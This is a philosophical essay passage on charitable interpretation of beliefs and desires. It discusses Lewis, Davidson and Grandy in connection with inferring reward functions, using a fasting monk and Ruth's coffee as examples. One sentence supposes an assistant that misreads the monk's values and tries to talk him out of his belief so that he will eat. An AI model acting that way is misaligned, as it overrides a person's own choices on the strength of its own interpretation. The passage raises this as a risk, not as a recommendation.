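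David Lewis applied charity to desires as well. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and trying to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Those facts include everything in Karl's brain, so Lewis's interpreter knows more than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer. Lewis still thought the interpreter needed to assume that Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of what he does, and that they are roughly the ones he ought to have, given his life so far. These assumptions constrain both the planner and the reward function, so they can rule out the interpretation that Karl hates everything he does and always chooses the worst option.

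One objection to charity is that the interpretation then depends partly on the interpreter's own standards. Suppose a monk fasts for a month. One interpreter, who can't imagine wanting to be hungry, concludes that the monk wants to eat but believes God will punish him if he does. Another, who admires self-denial, concludes that he values the fast itself. Each is being charitable by her own standards. An assistant that relied on the first interpretation might try to talk the monk out of his belief so that he would eat.

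Lewis anticipated the complaint that a judgment about what Karl ought to want is only our opinion, and asked in reply whether the critic would rather we used an opinion we don't hold. Davidson argued that interpreters need charity because a disagreement makes sense only against a background of agreement. If we decided a speaker was wrong about almost everything, we would have less reason to think we had understood him. Charity also allows for differences between people. Lewis let the interpreter ask what she would have wanted in Karl's place, and Richard Grandy proposed in 1973 that we prefer interpretations on which other people's beliefs and desires are related to each other and to the world much as ours are. The first interpreter could therefore ask what she would want after thirty years in a monastery.

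These replies convincingly defend making some assumption, but they don't justify every standard an interpreter might apply. Understanding Ruth at all may require assuming that she generally pursues what she wants, which is enough to reject the idea that she hates strong coffee and keeps choosing it by mistake. But her friends can understand her without agreeing on whether she worries too much about an evening cup.
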